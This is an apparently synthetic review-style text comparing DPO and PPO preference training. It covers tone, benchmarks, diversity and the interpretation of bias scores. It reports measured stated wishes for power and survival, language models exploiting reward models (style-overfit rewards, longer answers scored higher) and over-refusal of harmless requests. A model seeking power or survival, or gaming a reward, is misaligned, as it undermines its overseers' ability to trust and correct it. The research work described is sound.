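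| Model | Picked as more human-like | IFEval before | IFEval after | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 89.6% | 74.1 | 65.0 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 89.5% | 75.9 | 72.8 | +0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 79.6% | 63.8 | 54.5 | +1.07 |

These effects are large, but they may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use because the test questions came from the same procedure as the training questions. Most of the voters were high-school students who weren't native speakers of English, and they may have had a different sense of what sounds human. The original models' answers also often included a disclaimer about being a language model, which made the choice easy.

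Çalık and Akkuş describe the loss in performance as slight, which is fair for the average over all six benchmarks but not for IFEval, where two of the models lost more than 9 points. A model that has learned to chat may follow a required format less reliably. The study had no control trained on neutral pairs, so the loss could also come from DPO on any synthetic data. Qwen scored zero on difficult mathematics before and after training, so that benchmark could not show a decline for that model. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model invents personal details, such as a grandmother, so they did not measure the loss in honesty.

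The two experiments show that DPO makes a model's tone more or less human-like depending on which the preference pairs favour. Both started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the starting model cannot explain the opposite results. The sizes of the two effects are not comparable, because one experiment measured GPT-2's probabilities and the other counted people's votes.

### Stated wishes for power and survival

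*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) provides a little evidence about agency, which neither tone experiment tested. It gave DPO-trained models the questions that Perez and colleagues wrote about power, survival and wealth. The paper aimed to make models more risk-averse and used DPO on example choices as one baseline. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B's answers matched the behaviour being tested.

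| Behaviour | Before training | After DPO | After training on a written constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 52.9% | 55.4% | 95.1% |
| Power | 90.8% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| Survival | 69.4% | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Wealth | 79.0% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

DPO lowered all three agency-related rates by about 1 to 2 percentage points. This is weak evidence about DPO's effect on agency, because DPO also hardly changed risk aversion, its target. The constitution, by contrast, raised risk aversion by 42 points but changed the other answers by only a few, so even strong training on one trait can leave a model's stated wish for power almost unchanged. Preference pairs that contrast answers about power or shutdown might well change the agency-related rates, just as pairs about tone changed tone.

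### Rewarding human-likeness with reinforcement learning

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen3-32B into an AI companion. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on companion-style conversations and then, as in PPO-based RLHF, trained the model against separate reward models, one for empathy and one for human-likeness.

The reward model for human-likeness classifies replies as written by a person or a language model, like the judge in a Turing test. Some of its training examples are single replies without the surrounding conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that training without context made the reward model overfit to style. The resulting answers seemed human on the surface but did not fit what the user had said.

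Suppose the student tells the companion that the professor refused an extension, and the companion replies, "haha same, Mondays are the worst". Out of context, the reply looks like something a person would type, so a judge that sees only the reply gives it a high score. Reinforcement learning then makes such replies more common. Theory predicts this failure for PPO when a reward model misjudges answers the language model can produce.

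Zhang and colleagues corrected it by adding two kinds of training data. In the first, they took conversations between people and replaced the last reply with one from a language model, so that the reward model had to judge how well a reply followed from the conversation. In the second, they swapped the last user message between two conversations but kept the replies, so that each reply answered the wrong message and the reward model couldn't detect this from style. They report that the added context made the reward model's judgements more reliable.

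*AnthroDial* (2026), a benchmark of human-like dialogue, shows a similar gap between single replies and whole conversations. ECP, an earlier dialogue method, scored 0.81 for everyday chat when judged turn by turn but 0.62 when judged as a whole conversation. A reward based on single turns could therefore overstate how human-like a model has become.

DPO could learn the same misleading style cue from pairs of human and machine replies, so including the full conversation in each pair should help with DPO too.

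Other projects replace the learned reward model with a language model acting as a judge. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) used such a judge to train five small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to behave in a human-like way. The learning rate that suited the other models was too high for Gemma, so even a single method may need separate tuning for each model.

Human-likeness was the goal of all these reinforcement-learning projects, so an increase in it is not a bias. They show that reinforcement learning can be used to target human-likeness, but not how much of it PPO would add when training on general preferences. For DPO, the control in the DumT experiment provides one small result on this question, which points towards a less human-like tone. There is no PPO model trained on the same 500 random pairs, so this result cannot be used to rank the two methods.

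## What each method costs in performance

When PPO and DPO start from the same SFT model and use the same preference pairs, PPO tends to score slightly higher on general benchmarks. In the broadest comparison, PPO led by an average of 0.7 points on a 100-point scale but took about nine times as long to train. Much of the lead seems to come from sampling new answers during training, because DPO does far better when it samples them too. These results matter for comparing bias because a model that has changed little in training can look both less biased and less capable than one that has changed a lot.

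### Tuned PPO against DPO

By early 2024, DPO was doing well on academic benchmarks, but the best-known assistants were trained with PPO. Xu and colleagues asked whether better settings would close the gap. They trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and safety data, and Code Llama 34B on programming problems. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the current model generates new answers, a reward model or test cases label them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

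| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH dialogue, average reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

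The dialogue rewards come from a reward model that was not used in training. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers directly, and rated PPO's better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs labelled separately for helpfulness and safety, PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time without extra SFT or filtering. DPO applied to the ordinary SFT model gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. More SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. The resulting DPO model was more helpful than the PPO model (2.46 against 1.69, on a scale where a public model scores 0). Dropping pairs in which both answers were safe raised safety to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86. None of these DPO models came close to PPO on both measures.

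The gap was widest on code, but that result is the least informative about RLHF because the reward came from test cases, not people's preferences. DPO scored zero on CodeContests, which looks like a failed run because the model had begun to write meaningless snippets. PPO did not always help. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

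Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's results to three settings: advantage normalisation (rescaling the differences between actual and predicted reward within each batch), batches much larger than their baseline of 64, and slow updates of the reference model towards the model in training. On introductory APPS problems, PPO without these settings scored 18.0%, less than half the SFT model's score. Adding them one at a time raised the score to 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%. On dialogue, they raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO without them still scored well above DPO.

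Because the moving reference model follows the model being trained, the latter can drift far from its SFT version with little penalty, a side effect that matters for bias.

### How much the data, the algorithm and the reward model contribute

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used a wider set of tests, with 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model built on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. The SFT model's average score was 56.8. The last three columns give PPO's score minus DPO's.

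| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, though it was less truthful on four of them. It improved coding most consistently. Ivison and colleagues also list safety among its main strengths, with an average lead of 2.3 points, but nearly all of that lead comes from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of votes by website visitors. DPO was very slightly safer on three of the other four datasets. PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain part of their gain in reasoning.

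PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is small enough for chance to matter. Ivison and colleagues report that it is statistically significant across the datasets, but they list two scores for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a test of training speed. That 0.5-point difference is almost as large as the lead.

The choice of preference data affected performance far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the datasets tested, which included human and synthetic comparisons. Switching from DPO to PPO never added more than 1.2 points. With the UltraFeedback dataset, replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average by 0.6 points, mostly through a 5-point gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding more maths and coding prompts to PPO's training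 did not improve the average.

Ivison and colleagues rank data quality as having the largest effect on performance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The gap between data quality and the algorithm is much larger than the other gaps. Using DPO instead of PPO lowers scores on these benchmarks by about a point, while choosing the wrong preference data can lower them by several.

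The pattern held when they started from Llama 3 8B, a stronger base model. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the large reward model 65.8. (The paper's text says that DPO did better here, but its own scores show the opposite.)

### Five measures, inside and outside the training distribution

Average benchmark scores can hide behaviour that users notice. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) scored five qualities separately. They trained one SFT version of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on about 20,000 preference pairs, roughly half about following instructions and half about safety.

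A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged most of the answers against a reference answer. The factuality and conciseness scores are the share of answers it rated at least as good as the reference. Proactivity measures whether a refusal of a harmful request also offers useful guidance or a safe alternative. Safety combines three measures, including how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Diversity, which doesn't rely on Llama's ratings, measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

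In the table, the first number in each cell is for test prompts that resemble the training data. The second is the average for two test sets that differ from it.

| Measure | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.72 |
| Conciseness | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.49 |
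| Proactivity | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.67 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.21 |
| Safety | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.70 |
| Diversity | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.53 |

The four trained models had similar factuality and safety scores on familiar prompts but differed on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO were the most factual, while PPO was no more factual than the SFT model. PPO and DPO were the safest by a wide margin. On one of the unfamiliar sets, the SFT model answered 91% of harmful requests, ORPO 46%, KTO 34%, and PPO and DPO about 2% each.

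PPO and DPO differ most clearly in conciseness, which is also a measure of bias. DPO's answers became much longer than the prompts called for, as its loss tends to make them when annotators favour long answers. PPO's answers stayed about as concise as the SFT model's. The extra length probably helped DPO on proactivity, because a longer refusal has more room for advice. Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO best balances proactivity and conciseness, though that depends on how much someone minds a long answer. The methods hardly differed in factuality or conciseness when summarising Reddit posts, so DPO could still be brief when the task required it.

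Human annotators checked the judge's verdicts on 1,920 answers and agreed with 98.4% of the verdicts on safety, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. With only two possible labels, 63.2% is not far above what guessing could achieve. The large gap between PPO and DPO on conciseness is probably real, but smaller gaps may not be. The answers the annotators checked came from four other models, including the judge itself, not from the LLaMA-7B versions under test.

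The ranking may not carry over to other models either. LLaMA-7B dates from 2023, and its SFT stage contained no safety data, so the model had to learn almost all of its safe behaviour from the preference pairs. Current assistants usually learn some of it before preference training. Janiak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2, without PPO, and the order of the other methods changed. DPO answered about 42% of harmful requests on both unfamiliar sets, and KTO about 16%. If changing the base model can reverse the order of DPO and KTO on safety, it could presumably also reverse that of PPO and DPO.

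Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep the model's divergence from the SFT model below 6, because larger divergences led to many more refusals of harmless requests. They report no such limit for the other methods. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so PPO's SFT-like scores for factuality and conciseness may come partly from its stronger penalty.

### Less varied answers

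Preference training can also make a model's answers less varied. In the earlier calculation, an answer preferred 60% of the time came to be given 98% of the time, so the less popular answer almost disappeared. This loss of variety matters to someone who wants ten ideas for a story or a fair sample of views on a political question.

The main early evidence comes from a 2023 comparison of SFT with PPO-based RLHF by Robert Kirk and colleagues. According to Janiak and colleagues, Kirk's team found that RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar prompts but gave less diverse answers. Later researchers tried to limit the loss of diversity by replacing the usual divergence penalty in PPO or DPO with other measures of distance. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that these changes improved diversity but somewhat reduced alignment with preferences. Researchers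 were still studying the problem in October 2026, when *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* examined models' collapse towards default answers.

Janiak and colleagues' results suggest that PPO doesn't always reduce diversity more than DPO. Overall diversity scores hardly differ between the methods, but one component measure, which compares the meaning of the 16 answers, does. Averaged over four test sets, it was 6% lower for DPO than for the SFT model, 15% lower for KTO and only 1% lower for PPO. On two of the sets, PPO's answers were more varied than the SFT model's. PPO's strong penalty may explain this as well, since a model that stays near its starting point keeps more of its original variety.

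Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, affected diversity much more than the training method did. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased DPO's diversity score on one test set from 0.20 to 0.52.

Lower diversity can distort bias scores too. A score based on the worst of several answers, like the one in Li and colleagues' toxicity test, can fall just because the answers have become more alike. Sampling at low temperature can instead bring a bias back. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes an early RLHF model that expressed warmer sentiment towards every group but showed biases similar to the underlying model's when sampled at low temperature. Audits should therefore report the temperature and the average score over many answers.

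### PPO's algorithm or its online data?

Most of these studies compare online PPO with offline DPO, so they cannot show whether PPO performs better because of its algorithm or because it learns from answers generated during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied these two factors separately, using GRPO in place of PPO.

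Training started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In offline DPO, this model generated all the answers before training began. In online DPO, the latest version of the model generated them at every step, and in semi-online DPO, the model generating them was updated only every few steps. For general instructions, the same reward model scored the answers in every condition, and DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For maths, a program checked the answers.

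| Training | Math500, correct | AlpacaEval, win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well a model follows instructions, here with GPT-4o as the judge. The maths and instruction columns come from separate training runs.

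Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and both did much better than offline DPO. Offline and online DPO used the same loss and source of rewards, so the gap between them comes from online DPO's use of answers generated during training. Updating the model that generates these answers every 10 steps gave most of the benefit on AlpacaEval and maths, but less of it on Arena-Hard. GRPO has no critic, so this isn't a direct test of PPO, but the result makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning itself accounts for most of PPO's usual lead over DPO.

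Xu and colleagues found a similar result in dialogue, where iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. On code, however, iterative DPO made the SFT model worse, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO matched GRPO on maths. The choice of pairs may explain the difference. When the model could not solve a programming problem, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen answer, so the training data again included text that the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems.

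Online DPO also brings back some of the weaknesses that DPO was supposed to avoid. It needs a way to score new answers, and if it uses a reward model, the language model can learn to exploit it. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, answers grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Online DPO on general instructions also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on general instructions and maths together avoided that loss, with a score of 57.3% on Math500 and a 65.6% win rate on AlpacaEval.

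Anyone who chooses DPO to avoid a reward model's biases therefore has to accept the weaker performance of the offline version, because the online version reintroduces those biases.

### Compute, memory and tuning

Offline DPO trains much faster than PPO. For a model with 13 billion parameters and about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues report that DPO took 9 hours. PPO took 3 days on 256 TPUs (Google's AI chips), plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, or about nine times as long in total. They don't give the number of chips for the DPO run and used groups of both 128 and 256, so the difference in total computing could be larger.

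Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues sped this up by generating answers for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so PPO's lead shrank from 0.7 points to 0.1.

PPO also has to keep about twice as many models in memory as DPO. Online DPO falls between the two because it needs new answers and a way to score them, but no critic. Each training step uses only two answers per prompt, whereas GRPO uses a whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the 8-billion-parameter model and 8 more to generate answers. In the semi-online version, the two sets of GPUs can work in parallel between updates, which should save more time as models get larger.

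Tuning effort is harder to quantify. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates, and chose settings that earlier work had recommended. For PPO, they tried four values of $\beta$, several batch sizes and up to three passes through the prompts. More than one pass brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on code, untuned PPO did worse than no preference training at all, which shows how much poor settings can hurt performance.

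DPO training can also be unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw it diverge suddenly, and had to change the optimiser's settings to prevent this. When they updated the weights of the model generating the responses only every 100 steps, training on general instructions was too unstable to use, although the same interval worked well for maths.

### Reading a bias score beside a capability score

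If a DPO-trained model is less sycophantic than a PPO-trained one but also follows instructions less well, DPO may have avoided the bias or may just have changed the model less.

The student's email shows how this can happen. As before, annotators prefer an answer with a human-like remark 60% of the time. Suppose they also prefer an answer that proposes a new deadline 80% of the time, and that the two preferences are independent. The remark is an unwanted habit and the deadline is a useful one. If the model starts out including each in half of its answers, the formula for the shared optimum gives these results:

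| β | Human-like remark | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the DPO model ends up in the first row and the PPO model in the second, DPO looks 9 percentage points less biased and 14 points less capable. But PPO with a stronger penalty would have produced the same model as DPO, so the difference comes from how far training went rather than from the method.

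Experiments often leave this question open. Ivison and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, while Janiak and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.4. Equal values would not be enough for a fair comparison, because the learning rate and training length also affect how close a model gets to its optimum. A fairer test would compare models that have reached the same reward, or the same distance from the SFT model.

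Comparing DPO and PPO models that have the same reward score shows which method gives less bias for the same quality. The score must come from people or from a reward model that neither method used in training. Dai and colleagues describe how the score from PPO's own reward model can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls.

Distance from the SFT model is easier to measure. A researcher can sample answers from the trained model, subtract each answer's log-probability under the SFT model from its log-probability under the trained model, and average the differences. The SFT model has to stay fixed, even if training used a moving reference. Longer answers accumulate more divergence, so a wordy model can look further away than its behaviour suggests. Two models at the same distance may also have changed in different ways, one mostly in style and the other mostly in what it refuses.

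A single benchmark is also not enough to measure capability. Ivison and colleagues found that weakening PPO's penalty raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, but lowered its maths score. The reward model had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the model was partly learning to produce answers that GPT-4 prefers. In a longer run, the AlpacaEval 2 score was still rising after three passes through the prompts, while accuracy on precise formatting instructions peaked halfway through the first pass. The same checkpoint can therefore look undertrained or overtrained depending on the benchmark.

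The best approach is to train models with each method at several penalty strengths, save checkpoints during training and plot bias against quality for all of them. If one method produces less bias at every quality level that both reach, it has a real advantage. The comparison would also need several random seeds, particularly for PPO, whose runs can differ a lot. None of the head-to-head experiments above did this.

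Ivison and colleagues' Chatbot Arena models come closest to a matched pair. DPO raised instruction following from 44.2 to 50.8, and PPO raised it to 49.7. Safety fell from 91.8 to 67.3 under DPO but only to 79.4 under PPO, probably because Chatbot Arena's visitors often preferred toxic answers. PPO achieved five sixths of DPO's gain with about half of its loss in safety, which is hard to explain if PPO simply changed the model less overall. But safety may fall fastest late in training, in which case an earlier DPO checkpoint could have done equally well. Testing the DPO checkpoint at which instruction following first reached 49.7 would show whether PPO loses less safety for the same gain.
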